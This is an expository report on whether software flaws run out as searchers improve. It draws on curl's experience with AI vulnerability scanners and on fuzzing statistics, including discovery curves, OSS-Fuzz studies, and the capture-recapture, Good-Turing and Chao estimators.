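# Do discovered flaws run out, or does each stronger model find new ones?

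## What would it mean for the flaws to run out?

A search for flaws in a program usually finds many at first and fewer later. This may be because the program has few flaws left, or because the search method has found most of what it can. Telling these explanations apart has become a practical problem now that AI models find flaws in software that people and older tools had already searched for years. The same problem arises when testers probe AI models themselves for failures.

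The program curl shows how hard the two are to tell apart. It is a command-line tool and library for moving data over the internet, with more than twenty billion installations. Its 176,000 lines of C have been through years of automated testing and several paid audits. In the months before May 2026, its developers also scanned it with several AI tools and fixed two to three hundred bugs as a result. The code was then scanned with Mythos, an AI model that its maker, Anthropic, had at first offered only to selected organisations because it was so good at finding security flaws. Daniel Stenberg, curl's founder and lead developer, described the outcome in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026). The model's report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After some hours of work, curl's security team agreed with one of them, which was of low severity. Stenberg wrote that new flaws were slowly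 becoming harder to find.

By late August, discoveries of new flaws in curl seemed to have stopped. Stenberg's newsletter *Daniel's week, August 23, 2026* reported no newly confirmed vulnerabilities that week, and a day later Stenberg posted that Mythos could find no more and that Codex Security, OpenAI's scanner, showed an empty list. The security company Aisle then ran its own AI system on curl. *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero* (Fort, 2026) says that Aisle had sent 29 reports by the next day and that curl's team accepted six of them as vulnerabilities within days. Fort works for Aisle, which sells the tool, but curl's maintainers decided which reports were right. More vulnerabilities followed, and Stenberg's *Daniel's week, October 16, 2026* counted 24 published with a single release.

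### The terms

An artifact is one version of a program, or one set of an AI model's weights, that someone searches for flaws. Weights are the numbers, set by training, that determine how the model behaves. An artifact is fixed if it does not change during the search. A flaw is a defect with one underlying cause, however many inputs trigger it. A vulnerability is a software flaw that an attacker could use. Confirmed vulnerabilities usually receive an entry, called a CVE, in a public catalogue. The curl project had published 188 CVEs by May 2026.

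A flaw class is a group of flaws with the same kind of cause, such as memory errors, in which a program reads or writes memory it should not touch. New classes can stop appearing well before new flaws do. In May, *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* noted that AI tools had found many new instances of familiar kinds of error in curl, but no error of a new kind.

A searcher is anyone or anything that looks for flaws, such as a person, a fuzzer, or an AI model together with its harness. A fuzzer is a program that feeds large numbers of generated inputs to software and watches for failures. A harness is the software around an AI model that gives it tools, sets its tasks and checks its findings. When the artifact being searched is itself an AI model, the search is usually called red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make the model misbehave in order to find its failures. Every searcher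 relies on an oracle, the check that decides whether a behaviour counts as a flaw. A fuzzer's oracle is often a crash detector, while the final oracle for reports that reach curl is a handful of maintainers.

In this report, effort means the amount of searching with one method, measured in inputs, hours, queries or money. Capability means which flaws a searcher can find at all, and how much effort it needs to find each one.

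### Why the curve flattens

Suppose that a searcher makes *n* tries at a fixed artifact, and that every try has the same probability *p_i* of revealing flaw number *i*, whatever the earlier tries found. This *p_i* is the flaw's detection probability. Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, give the number of distinct flaws that the searcher can expect to have found:

S(n) = Σ[1 − (1 − p_i)^n]

One try misses flaw *i* with probability 1 − p_i, so *n* tries all miss it with probability (1 − p_i)^n. Subtracting that from one gives the chance that at least one try finds the flaw. The formula adds up these chances over every flaw in the artifact, and plotting the total against *n* gives the discovery curve.

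Böhme and Falk picture the process as drawing coloured balls from an urn and putting each ball back. Each ball is an input, its colours are what that input reveals, and S(n) is the number of different colours seen after *n* draws. In a search for flaws, nearly all the balls are blank. A few colours are fairly common, while others may appear on one ball in a billion.

Common flaws turn up early, and after that most tries that reveal a flaw reveal one already seen. If p_i is the chance that a single try reveals flaw *i*, then after *n* tries, one more adds Σ p_i(1 − p_i)^n new flaws on average, which falls as *n* grows. If one try in a hundred reveals a flaw, the chance of having found it is 63% after 100 tries and 99% after 500. If one try in a million reveals it, an even chance of finding it takes about 693,000 tries.

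The curve levels off at the number of flaws that the particular searcher can detect, which may be far below the number that exist. As the tries add up, the chance of having found any given flaw approaches one, unless the searcher's probability of detecting it is zero.

*STADS* (Böhme, 2018), which treats software testing the way ecologists treat counting species, explains how such zeros arise. A fuzzer may generate only inputs up to a certain size, or only inputs in a valid format, and so miss flaws that only longer or malformed inputs trigger. Ecologists have the same problem with nets that let small animals through and light traps that don't attract every insect.

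A search can also report zero flaws because of its oracle, the check that decides whether a program has misbehaved. One of the six flaws that Aisle found in August was a memory error. The other five involved areas such as cookies and certificate checks, where a program can do the wrong thing without crashing. A fuzzer that detects only crashes could trigger all five repeatedly without recording any of them.

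In the formula, effort is *n* and capability is the whole list of *p_i*. Running the same fuzzer on twice as many machines can double the number of tries, which moves the search further along the same curve. A different searcher has a different list of *p_i*, and so a different curve with its own ceiling. Böhme and Falk quote a related comment by the fuzzing researcher Cornelius Aschermann, who said that the difficulty of a bug is not fixed and that better ways of generating inputs can reduce the effort needed to find it by orders of magnitude.

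The formula is a simplification because it treats detection probabilities as fixed. Many fuzzers keep the inputs that reached new code and build on them, which changes those probabilities during the search. An AI model that takes notes as it works presumably does something similar. The curve for such a searcher can steepen again for a while, but Böhme argues that for fuzzers the changes in probability shrink as the search goes on.

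### Eight flaws and three searchers

Suppose an artifact has eight flaws, A to H, and three searchers differ in their ability to find them. Nobody repairs any flaws during the search. The table gives searcher 1's chance of finding each flaw in a single try, but for the other two searchers it shows only whether they can find the flaw at all.

| Flaw | Searcher 1 | Searcher 2 | Searcher 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
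| A | 1 in 10 | no | yes |
| B | 1 in 100 | yes | yes |
| C | 1 in 1,000 | no | no |
| D | 1 in 10,000 | yes | no |
| E | never | yes | yes |
| F | never | yes | yes |
| G | never | yes | yes |
| H | never | no | yes |
| Found when searching alone | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| New when searching in this order | 4 | 3 | 1 |

By the formula, searcher 1 should find an average of 1.7 flaws in 100 tries, 2.7 in 1,000, 3.6 in 10,000 and 4.0 in 100,000. Up to 10,000 tries, each tenfold increase adds about one flaw, but the average is still 4.0 after a million. Anyone watching only this searcher would think the search had finished, even though half the flaws remained.

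Searcher 2 then finds B and D again and adds E, F and G. Searcher 3 adds H. Searcher 3 is the strongest of the three because it can find the most flaws alone, yet it misses C and D, and only the weakest searcher can find C. A stronger searcher doesn't necessarily find everything a weaker one does, so a tester who retires the old tool when the new one arrives may miss flaws that the old one would have found.

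The bottom row also depends on the order in which the searchers go. In the reverse order, searcher 3 would have found six flaws, searcher 2 would have added only D, and searcher 1 only C. Order also matters when interpreting Mythos's single confirmed find in curl. Stenberg took it as a sign that the model was at most slightly better than earlier tools, but he acknowledged in the same post that those tools had more and easier bugs to find. A model that searches late and finds few flaws may be weak, or it may be strong but have only the flaws that earlier searchers missed left to find. We can't tell which from the number of flaws alone.

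The August episode also does not show that Aisle's system was more capable. Fort credits the system built around the AI model, but gives no figures for how much effort either side made.

### Three claims that share a name

People use "saturation" for claims of very different strength. The weakest is that one searcher has stalled on one artifact. A tester can check this by running the same searcher on that artifact for longer, but a single empty result isn't enough to establish it. Stenberg's August post relayed Mythos's report that it could find no more flaws, which is weaker evidence than a long run with a measured discovery curve. In *Daniel's week, November 14, 2026*, Stenberg credited Anthropic with a more serious find in curl, a high-severity flaw. According to Stenberg (2026), in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*, the project had published only two others at that level since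 2021. Anthropic may have used a newer model by then, or searched for longer.

A stronger claim is that every known searcher has stopped finding new flaws. It covers only the searchers people have tried, and holds only until the next one arrives. curl came close to meeting it on 24 August, when Mythos, Codex Security and a third AI scanner, Zeropath, had turned up nothing further, but that lasted about a day.

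The boldest claim is that no flaws remain. In the example, this becomes true once all eight flaws have been found and repaired, but the three searchers couldn't know it, because their records would look the same if there were a ninth flaw that none of them could find. When a searcher finds nothing, that is evidence about the flaws it could have found, but little evidence about the rest. To support this claim, a tester needs some further reason to think that there are no flaws all three searchers would miss.

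### What muddies real counts

The formula describes one searcher examining a fixed artifact with a fixed oracle. Published flaw counts rarely come from such conditions.

When developers repair a reported flaw, later searchers have one fewer easy flaw to find, which makes them look worse than they are. A repair can also raise or lower the number of flaws left to find. If a flaw stops the program early, it may hide another that can be reached only after the first is repaired. Other changes remove flaws that nobody had found. The Mythos report credited curl's capped buffers and checked number parsing with preventing whole classes of error.

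Developers keep changing the code, and new code brings new flaws. By late September, 23 days after its previous release, curl had at least 166 new bug fixes, according to Stenberg's *Daniel's week, September 25, 2026*. Scans in August and October therefore search somewhat different programs. But new code is unlikely to account for most of the flaws found that autumn. Most of the 22 vulnerabilities then awaiting publication also needed fixes in older branches of curl, according to the same newsletter, so they had been there for some time.

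The amount of searching varies too, and usually nobody records it. Stenberg (2026), in *A curl audit by Aisle*, writes that many people and AI systems probe curl every day, and that the project cannot say how many. This makes the number of flaws found hard to forecast. In late May the project estimated that it might publish 55 CVEs in 2026. Stenberg's *Daniel's week, September 18, 2026* reports that by mid-September it had published 45 and had at least 20 more waiting. Those totals reflect both extra effort and better tools, and they don't show how much each contributed.

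Duplicates inflate any count of reports, because two reports with the same underlying cause describe one flaw. Stenberg (2026) points out in *High volume AI vulnerability reports* that duplicates arise when more than one person runs the same tools. They are still worth recording, because how often searchers find the same flaws again is a clue to how many are left.

The oracle can also change, and then the same findings give a different count. In November Anthropic's OSS-Scanner, a service that checks important open-source projects, sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities in one email. In *curl on OSS-Scanner*, Stenberg (2026) reports that the maintainers judged five to be vulnerabilities and 36 to be ordinary bugs. Three others were not bugs, and one had the matter backwards. The scanner's yield was thus 45 by its own count, 41 if we count everything the maintainers accepted as a bug, and 5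 if we count only what they accepted as a vulnerability. The maintainers had also become stricter about what they called a low-severity vulnerability, so some of the 36 might have counted as vulnerabilities a year earlier. If curl's yearly total falls after this, part of the fall will come from the stricter rule.

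## What happens when the same fuzzer keeps running?

Fuzzers give the cleanest evidence on how many more flaws one searcher finds by working longer, because they can run for months on the same settings and they count every input they try.

### How a coverage-guided fuzzer searches

Most widely used fuzzers are coverage-guided, which means that they record which parts of the program each input runs. Ding and Le Goues, in *An Empirical Study of OSS-Fuzz Bugs*, set out the procedure. The user supplies some starting inputs, called seeds, and the fuzzer runs the program on them to see what code they reach. It then repeats a loop until time runs out:

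1. Pick one of the stored inputs.
2. Mutate it, for example by flipping a bit.
3. Run the program on the result.
4. If the program fails, report the failure.
5. If it doesn't fail, but the new input reaches code that no earlier input reached, store that input for later rounds.

The fuzzer also needs a test driver, a small program that passes each input to the code under test and determines which functions the inputs can reach. Fuzzing researchers often call this driver a harness, but it is unrelated to the harness around an AI model.

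A fuzzer gets past obstacles by storing useful inputs. In a talk at Never Work in Theory, Böhme described a program that reads four characters, checks them one at a time, and crashes if they spell "bad!". Each character has 256 possible values, so a fuzzer that guesses all four at random needs about four billion inputs on average. A coverage-guided fuzzer starts from any four characters and changes one at a time. About one change in 1,024 puts a "b" in the first position, and the fuzzer stores that input because it reaches the second check. With two stored inputs, it picks the useful one half the time, so getting the "a" takes about 2,048 more tries. The last two characters take about 3,072 and 4,096, for a total of roughly 10,000.

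This works only if partial progress reaches new code. If the program compared all four characters in a single step, the fuzzer would discard an input with three of them right. *Tumbling Down the Rabbit Hole* (2024) notes that fuzzers such as AFL, a popular coverage-guided one, have trouble with tight conditions like this. But once an input passes the check, the fuzzer can mutate it to explore the code behind the check, and flaws that it had almost no chance of finding can become fairly easy to find.

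### Each new discovery costs more than the last

Böhme and Falk measured how much more a fuzzer finds when it generates more inputs, using over four years of processor time on almost 300 open-source programs. LibFuzzer, another coverage-guided fuzzer, ran in six-hour runs on 263 programs from OSS-Fuzz, Google's fuzzing service for open-source software, and 25 programs with known vulnerabilities. AFL ran for four days on each of six more programs, except the XML library libxml2, which it fuzzed for 90 days. Each experiment had 4 to 20 repetitions.

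The OSS-Fuzz projects came with seeds, but LibFuzzer soon stopped reaching anything new when it started from them, so Böhme and Falk removed the seeds. Their curves for these programs therefore show a fuzzer starting from scratch, not what six more hours would add to years of earlier fuzzing.

They describe their results in terms of numbers of machines, but they simulated the extra machines by rescaling time. If one machine made a discovery after 64 minutes, they assumed 64 machines would make it after one minute. This requires every machine to be able to use every stored input immediately. That requirement matters a great deal, because when they ran 32 coverage-guided fuzzers that didn't share stored inputs, these scaled little better than 32 fuzzers with no coverage guidance. The rescaling doesn't affect what the results show about one fuzzer that keeps running, since the underlying data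 come from longer runs.

Böhme and Falk sum up the results in three empirical laws. The first is that multiplying the number of inputs by a given factor adds at most a constant number of discoveries. If doubling the inputs from one million to two million reveals one new flaw, the next new flaw takes another doubling, to four million. They tested this by fitting a straight line to the number of extra discoveries against the logarithm of the number of machines. On the OSS-Fuzz programs, the line explained 98.8% of the variation in the number of runs that ended in a crash, and over 99% for two measures of code coverage. For vulnerabilities in the 25 other programs, it explained 97% to 99%.

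These fits are less conclusive than they look. The OSS-Fuzz data cover only an eightfold increase in inputs, and many kinds of curve look straight over so short a range. The vulnerability counts combine results from 25 programs, and LibFuzzer stopped at the first crash in each, so they don't show that a single program keeps yielding new flaws. The long curves for single programs measure code reached or inputs stored, not flaws found.

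The second law is that a fuzzer running on more machines finds the same things proportionally faster. With 512 machines, LibFuzzer would take less than a minute to find the crashes that took one machine almost six hours. This follows from the way Böhme and Falk rescaled time, so their data couldn't have contradicted it.

The third law concerns the chance of finding a particular flaw within a fixed time. This chance grows roughly in proportion to the number of machines until discovery becomes likely, then levels off towards one. Some flaws were much harder to find than others. LibFuzzer found one vulnerability within 20 seconds in all twenty runs, but never found two others in six hours.

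Böhme and Falk use a hypothetical case to show how many more machines it takes to keep finding bugs. Google fuzzes its software on 25,000 machines for a month and stops finding bugs. It then uses 2.5 million machines for a month, finds five critical bugs and fixes them. They estimate that an attacker running the same fuzzer on 5 million machines has at most about a 15% chance of finding another critical bug, and that an attacker with 250 million machines finds at most five.

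The published figure of 15% seems too low. If a hundredfold increase brings five bugs and growth is logarithmic, a doubling brings 5 × log 2 / log 100, or about 0.75 bugs on average. The chance of finding at least one is then about 50%. The 15% equals log 2 / log 100, which apparently omits the multiplication by five.

### Where the logarithm comes from

The number of flaws found grows logarithmically if flaws differ widely in how hard they are to find. By the formula for S(n), a flaw with detection probability *p* has about a 10% chance of having been found after 0.1/*p* tries, 63% after 1/*p* tries and over 99.99% after 10/*p* tries. The flaw therefore goes from probably unfound to almost certainly found over about two tenfold increases in tries. So after *n* tries, the fuzzer has found roughly those flaws whose detection probability is above 1/*n*.

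Now suppose that every power of ten contains the same number of flaws, *k*. There are *k* flaws with probabilities between 0.01 and 0.1, another *k* between 0.001 and 0.01, and so on. Each tenfold increase in *n* then brings one more group of *k* flaws within reach. In calculus terms, the density of flaws at probability *p* is k/(p ln 10), and for small *p* the chance that *n* tries all miss a flaw is about e^(−pn). The rate of discovery is therefore

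dS/dn ≈ ∫ [k/(p ln 10)] · p · e^(−pn) dp ≈ k/(n ln 10)

which integrates to S(n) ≈ k log₁₀ n plus a constant. The approximation holds while *n* is large enough to have found the easiest flaws but too small to have found the hardest.

For a concrete case, let a program have 100 flaws: ten with a detection probability of 10⁻¹, ten with 10⁻², and so on down to ten with 10⁻¹⁰. The formula for S(n) gives these averages:

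| Tries | Flaws found | Gain from the last tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| 10² | 17.4 | 9.8 |
| 10³ | 27.4 | 10.0 |
| 10⁸ | 77.4 | 10.0 |
| 10⁹ | 87.3 | 9.9 |
| 10¹⁰ | 96.3 | 9.0 |
| 10¹¹ | 100.0 | 3.7 |
| 10¹² | 100.0 | 0.0 |

Each tenfold increase in tries finds about ten more flaws, and this growth is as steady at a hundred million tries as at a thousand, even though more than three quarters of the flaws have been found by then. Up to that point, the curve would look almost the same if the program had another ten flaws at 10⁻¹¹, ten more at 10⁻¹², and so on forever. Steady logarithmic growth therefore shows only that the fuzzer hasn't yet reached the hardest flaws, not that the supply is endless.

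The remaining flaws can take a long time to reach. At 1,000 inputs per second, a fuzzer makes a billion tries in under 12 days, but 10¹¹ tries take more than three years. On an ordinary graph of flaws against days, the curve would flatten long before then, even while it rose in a straight line on a logarithmic scale.

Böhme and Falk ran a similar simulation with random detection probabilities, distributed so that a flaw's probability was as likely to fall between 1/4 and 1/2 as between 1/8 and 1/4, and so on down. With a single flaw, they got the S-shaped curve of the third law. With a thousand, the S-curves added up to nearly logarithmic growth. When they instead drew the probabilities evenly between zero and one, growth was slower than logarithmic, because ten times as many machines would already find most of the flaws. Logarithmic growth therefore depends on how the detection probabilities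 are distributed, and a program with a different distribution needn't show it.

### Where the pattern breaks

In AFL's runs on the six larger programs, the number of stored inputs grew logarithmically for three and more slowly for the other three. Code coverage mostly grew more slowly than logarithmically. For the network analyser Wireshark, Böhme and Falk found no difference in coverage between 8 and 64 simulated machines after 45 minutes. The coverage curve would look the same whether AFL had reached nearly everything it could in Wireshark or was stuck at an obstacle that it would eventually have passed.

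In libxml2, by contrast, coverage suddenly rose faster than expected, so Böhme and Falk extended those runs to 90 days. Both coverage and the number of stored inputs showed two separate phases of logarithmic growth, each with a fit above 99%. Extrapolating from the first phase would have underestimated later growth. Böhme and Falk don't identify the cause, but we would expect a second phase if AFL got past an obstacle into a large unexplored part of the program. The runs measured the code reached, so we can't tell from them how many flaws that part contained.

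A second burst is possible even if no detection probability ever changes. Microsoft Research's *Equation of a Fuzzing Curve*, a blog post from 2014, gives a version of the formula for S(n) in which detection probabilities vary continuously:

U(N) = ∫ G(p)(1 − e^(−pN)) dp

Here U(N) corresponds to S(n), and G(p) describes how many flaws have each detection probability. In the post, a few groups of flaws, each with a single detection probability, were enough to fit real fuzzing curves almost perfectly.

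However, a good fit doesn't make the curve predictable, as Microsoft Research explains in the second part of the post. A program might have 50 flaws that each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of being found on any try, and 50 more that each have a one-in-ten-million chance. After 20,000 tries, the fuzzer would have found the first 50 and probably none of the others, and its curve would have been flat for most of the run. Anyone fitting the data would conclude that the total was 50, but ten million tries would reveal about 32 more. However long a fuzzer has run, there could be another group of flaws too rare for it to have found yet.

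The post also argues that G(p) depends more on the fuzzer than on the program. After a sophisticated fuzzer has run millions of inputs and seems to have found everything, a new one written in five lines of Python can find many more bugs. The post therefore recommends running two fuzzers for a month over running one for two months. This advice rests on experience rather than a controlled comparison, but other cases are consistent with it. The image programs ImageMagick and GraphicsMagick had already been widely fuzzed and audited when volunteers added them to OSS-Fuzz in 2017 and 2018. Gaynor's *Notes on fuzzing ImageMagick and GraphicsMagick* reports that OSS-Fuzz began finding security issues within hours and went on to find more than 425. OSS-Fuzz brought continuous effort as well as a different setup, so variety alone can't explain the result.

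### Years of fuzzing on changing programs

OSS-Fuzz has run since 2016, which makes it the longest large-scale record of fuzzing. *Raise or Check?* (Kato, Shirai and colleagues, 2026) reports that OSS-Fuzz was fuzzing 1,320 projects by August 2025. It normally builds and fuzzes the current version of each project once a day, so the program keeps changing over the years it is fuzzed.

*Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (Shirai, Nourry and colleagues, 2025) examined about 1.12 million sessions from 878 of these projects. In the first session, the fuzzers found a bug in 36% of projects. The share fell to 20% in the second session and below 5% by the 26th. After that it settled at a median of 2.19% per session, with only a slight downward trend over more than 2,000 sessions.

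If a program stays fixed and the total number of flaws found grows logarithmically, the discovery rate falls in proportion to 1/*n*, so the 2,000th session should find about one seventy-seventh as much as the 26th. The actual rate only roughly halved. The comparison is rough because only the projects that joined earliest had 2,000 sessions, but the gap is large, so the fuzzers must have been getting new flaws to find or new ways to reach old ones.

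Many of the bugs that a fuzzer finds as it keeps running come from new code. Kato and colleagues cite a study by Zhu and colleagues in which 77% of the bugs that OSS-Fuzz found were recent introductions. Estimates of how long bugs go undetected vary widely. Another study they cite, by Keller and colleagues, put the median time from a bug's introduction to its repair at 324 days, with only about two of those days coming after detection, but Ding and Le Goues give a median time to detection of five days. If the longer estimate is right, many late discoveries were flaws that the fuzzers had missed for months.

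The coverage data also point to change in the programs. Among sessions that found a bug, coverage had risen in 52% and fallen in 28%. Among those that found none, it was unchanged in 61%. Falling coverage often means that developers have added code that the fuzzer doesn't reach. Shirai and colleagues give the example of Mbed TLS, a cryptography library whose code grew steadily over years of fuzzing while the number of lines that the fuzzers ran stayed almost the same.

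Ding and Le Goues studied 23,907 bugs that OSS-Fuzz had found in 316 projects by October 2020. In many projects, they saw short bursts of discovery separated by long quiet periods. This is partly because OSS-Fuzz gives more computing power to drivers that are reaching new code. Repairs may also contribute, since fixing one flaw can expose others that it hid. Of the bugs that OSS-Fuzz checked for blocking, 11% occurred so often that they kept the fuzzer from testing the code beyond them. Developers took a median of 12 days to fix these bugs, compared with 4 days for the others.

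### When the test driver changes

A fuzzer can also stall because its driver never calls the code that contains the remaining flaws. Shirai and colleagues cite a study by Gao and colleagues that traced 61.7% of the obstacles behind stalled coverage to the driver's design. *InsightQL* (2025) similarly reports that most of the largest obstacles in the libraries LibPNG, igraph and OpenSSL didn't depend on the input. Running the fuzzer longer often can't remove such obstacles, but a developer can do so by adding the missing function call.

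Changing the driver does seem to help the fuzzer find more bugs. In *An Empirical Study of Fuzz Harness Degradation*, Görz, Schilling and colleagues (2025) followed 342 OSS-Fuzz projects written in C or C++ through 9,609 driver versions. For more than 6,000 updates, they compared the week before the update with the week after. The number of bugs found per changed line of code rose by an estimated 0.01, a difference too consistent to be chance, and discoveries spiked in the first days. Most of the improvement came from drivers that had been finding almost nothing, and average coverage hardly changed.

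Developers often update a driver at the same time as the program, so some of the burst probably came from flaws in new code. Dividing by the number of changed lines corrects for the amount of new code, but not for how risky it is. After the burst, the rate stayed surprisingly stable even when nobody updated the driver again. This fits Shirai and colleagues' account, in which changes to the program keep introducing flaws for an otherwise unchanged search to find.

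Sometimes a driver fails without anyone noticing. From the end of 2022 until early 2024, curl's fuzzing was largely ineffective because OpenSSL, a library some of the drivers needed, no longer built correctly. The remaining drivers kept running, so the process didn't stop. Years of clean results can include long periods when the fuzzer was hardly testing the program.

A fuzzer that has stopped finding new flaws can still have missed many. GStreamer, the media framework of the GNOME desktop, had been on OSS-Fuzz for seven years when a GitHub researcher found 29 new vulnerabilities in it in December 2024. GitHub's *Bugs that survive the heat of continuous fuzzing* explains that GStreamer had only two active drivers, compared with OpenSSL's 139, and that they reached about 19% of GStreamer's code. The researcher also used new seeds. GitHub's *Uncovering GStreamer secrets* says these came from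 a generator built for the purpose, because ordinary media files are so large that they slow fuzzing.

New seeds can help even when the driver stays the same. In *Quality-Assured Fuzz Harness Generation via the Four Principles Framework* (2026), researchers reran 14 drivers from four projects that had produced no crashes, this time with seeds aimed at particular code, and found five more bugs. Adding drivers was less reliable. In five projects where their highest-ranked drivers had found bugs, they ran 25 more drivers aimed at functions they had ranked as less dangerous, and found no new memory errors within the ten-hour limit. *Understanding Gaps in LLM Pipelines Towards Scalable Fuzzing Harness Generation* (2025), however, reports new bugs in established projects, including the image library Exiv2, from AI-written drivers that ran for an hour each.

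Most fuzzers cannot trigger some flaws, whatever the driver does, because they limit the size of each input and the time each run may take. AFL's size limit is about a megabyte, but one vulnerability in libxml2, the library that AFL fuzzed for 90 days, needs an input of more than two gigabytes. Another, in the PDF library Poppler, took 12 hours to trigger, while fuzzers typically allow each input a few milliseconds.

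## Can the flaws already found show how many are left?

A discovery curve records only new finds, but repeat finds also help show how many flaws are left. If a fuzzer has found nearly every flaw on its list many times, it has probably found most of what it can find. If it has found most of them only once, there are probably others it hasn't found yet. Ecologists use the same reasoning to estimate how many species live in a forest from the animals they trap. Their formulas need only the number of times each species was caught.

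### Two searchers and their overlap

To estimate the number of fish in a lake, an ecologist can catch some, mark them, put them back and later catch a second batch. If a fifth of the second batch is marked, the first batch was probably about a fifth of all the fish. This method, called capture–recapture, also works for flaws if two searchers examine the same program and nobody repairs anything in between.

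Let searcher 1 find n₁ flaws and searcher 2 find n₂, with *m* flaws on both lists. Searcher 2 has then found a share m/n₁ of searcher 1's flaws. If it has found the same share of all *N* flaws in the program, m/n₁ equals n₂/N, and so

N ≈ n₁n₂/m

In the earlier example with eight flaws, searcher 1 eventually finds four, searcher 2 finds five, and two are on both lists. The estimate is 4 × 5 / 2 = 10, which is two too many. Searcher 3 finds six flaws, including four that searcher 2 also finds, so the estimate from those two searchers is 5 × 6 / 4 = 7.5.

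Small counts explain part of these errors, but larger counts wouldn't remove the main problem. The formula assumes that flaws on one list are no more or less likely than other flaws to be on the second list. Suppose a program has 50 easy flaws and 50 hard ones, and each searcher finds 80% of the easy flaws and 10% of the hard ones. Each list then has 45 flaws on average, and about 32.5 are on both, so the formula gives an estimate of only 62 flaws. The estimate is too low because both searchers found most of the easy flaws, and the large overlap makes it look as if few flaws are left.

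When searchers specialise, the estimate can be too high instead of too low. Suppose one searcher finds 80% of 50 memory errors and 10% of 50 logic errors, and another does the reverse. Each finds 45 flaws, but they share only eight, so the estimate is 253 flaws when there are only 100. Low overlap can mean that many flaws remain or that the two searchers are good at finding different kinds.

### The chance that the next try finds something new

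A single searcher's record is enough to estimate residual risk, the chance that its next try reveals something new. The formula comes from wartime codebreaking. Alan Turing developed it while working on Enigma, and I. J. Good later published it. If f₁ is the number of flaws that have turned up exactly once in *n* tries, the Good–Turing estimate is

U ≈ f₁/n

To see why, suppose the tries are put in a random order. The last one revealed something new only if its flaw appears nowhere else in the record, which is true of f₁ of the *n* tries. The chance that it did is therefore f₁/*n*, which can be calculated without knowing the detection probabilities. The expected value of f₁ is Σ n·p_i(1 − p_i)^(n−1), and dividing this by *n* gives almost exactly the earlier expression for the number of new flaws that one more try should add.

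Fuzzers often find no flaws, which leaves nothing to count. Böhme instead counts paths, the routes inputs take through the program. Each path counts as a species, and a path that ends in a crash counts as a different species from one that doesn't. If no input has crashed so far, any input that would crash must belong to a species the fuzzer hasn't seen. The chance that the next input crashes therefore can't exceed the chance that it takes a new path, which f₁/n estimates. This bound may greatly overstate the danger, because most new paths are harmless. It also covers only the inputs this fuzzer can generate and the failures its oracle can recognise.

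### A lower bound on the total

Residual risk concerns the next try. To estimate how many flaws are still unfound, the statistician Anne Chao also used f₂, the number that have turned up exactly twice. If S(n) is the number found so far, then for large *n* the total is at least about

S(n) + f₁²/(2f₂)

With ten flaws seen once and ten seen twice, the formula adds five unseen flaws. With ten seen once and only two seen twice, it adds 25, because the searcher found most of the rarer flaws only once and has probably missed many like them.

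The formula gives a lower bound because of the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. If the searcher meets flaw *i* an average of λ_i = n·p_i times, its chances of meeting that flaw zero, one or two times are about e^(−λ_i), λ_i·e^(−λ_i) and λ_i²·e^(−λ_i)/2. Summing these over all flaws gives the expected values of f₀, f₁ and f₂, where f₀ is the unknown number of unseen flaws. The inequality implies that these expected values satisfy f₁² ≤ f₀ × 2f₂, so f₀ is at least f₁²/(2f₂). The bound is exact when every flaw is equally hard to find, and it falls further below the true number as the differences in difficulty grow.

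Those differences are enormous when discoveries follow the logarithmic law of the previous section. In its example of 100 flaws, with ten at each power of ten in rarity, the fuzzer finds an average of 27.4 flaws in 1,000 tries. About 4.7 of them have turned up once and 1.9 twice, so Chao's formula adds roughly six more, although nearly 73 remain. After a hundred million tries the formula still adds about six, when the true number is almost 23. The Good–Turing estimate after 1,000 tries, however, is 4.7/1,000, almost exactly the average number of new flaws that the next try will find. The record of discoveries is therefore good evidence about what the same search will find soon, but much weaker evidence about how many flaws exist.

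### A week on libjpeg-turbo

Böhme demonstrated both formulas by running AFL for a week on libjpeg-turbo, an image library that many browsers use. The estimated totals below for the first 12 and 24 hours come from putting the published counts into Chao's formula.

| Time | Paths found | Seen once | Seen twice | Estimated total | Estimated share found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 4,944 | 447 | 70 | 6,371 | 77.6% |
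| 24 hours | about 5,100 | 95 | 42 | about 5,200 | 97.7% |
| 7 days | 5,392 | – | – | 5,408 | 99.7% |

Between 12 and 24 hours, the Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next input would find a new path fell from 7 in a million to 0.8 in a million. At AFL's speed, that meant a new path every 15 minutes instead of every minute and a half. AFL's own display would have misled a tester into thinking discovery was speeding up, because it showed that the last new path had appeared 18 minutes earlier at the 12-hour mark and 31 seconds earlier at the 24-hour mark.

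A chance of eight in ten million per input was not negligible, because AFL was generating more than 60 million inputs every 12 hours. The estimate's precision also depends on the detection probabilities staying fixed. If they do, 95 singletons imply a random error of roughly 15%. A more general proof that Böhme cites puts the mean squared error below 1/n, but that bound is too loose to be useful here because it would allow a typical error over a hundred times the size of the estimate.

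The estimated totals are shakier. Böhme concludes that a tester might reasonably stop after a day, because six more days raised the estimated share by only two percentage points. But AFL found about 300 more paths in those six days, when Chao's formula had put the number left at about 107. The 12-hour figures err in the opposite direction. Böhme also uses a formula for extrapolating the curve by *m* more tries:

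S(n + m) ≈ S(n) + f̂₀[1 − (1 − f₁/(n·f̂₀ + f₁))^m]

Here f̂₀ is the estimated number of unseen paths. With the 12-hour counts, the formula predicts about 370 new paths in the next 12 hours, but AFL found about 150.

Forecasts of how much of the code AFL would run were more accurate, coming within one percentage point of the actual figure in eight of eleven cases. The least accurate, made after ten minutes, predicted that coverage would reach 71.7% five minutes later, but it reached 83.3%. All of these figures concern paths and code. The experiment could not test an estimate of the number of flaws because AFL found no crashes in libjpeg-turbo that week.

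### Why a fuzzer that learns upsets the estimates

A coverage-guided fuzzer breaks the formulas' assumption that detection probabilities stay fixed. In the earlier "bad!" program, the chance of a crash is usually zero until the fuzzer has stored an input starting with "bad". After that, about one in 1,024 changes to that input triggers the crash. No one could have predicted this increase from the record up to that point.

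Sudden access to new code makes estimates too low, but they can then become too high. A newly stored input may open up many paths that the fuzzer has seen only once. These paths look rare at first, so the formula adds many unseen paths to the estimate. As the fuzzer keeps mutating the stored input, the same paths keep recurring and the estimate falls sharply. This would explain why the number of singletons in libjpeg-turbo fell so steeply between 12 and 24 hours.

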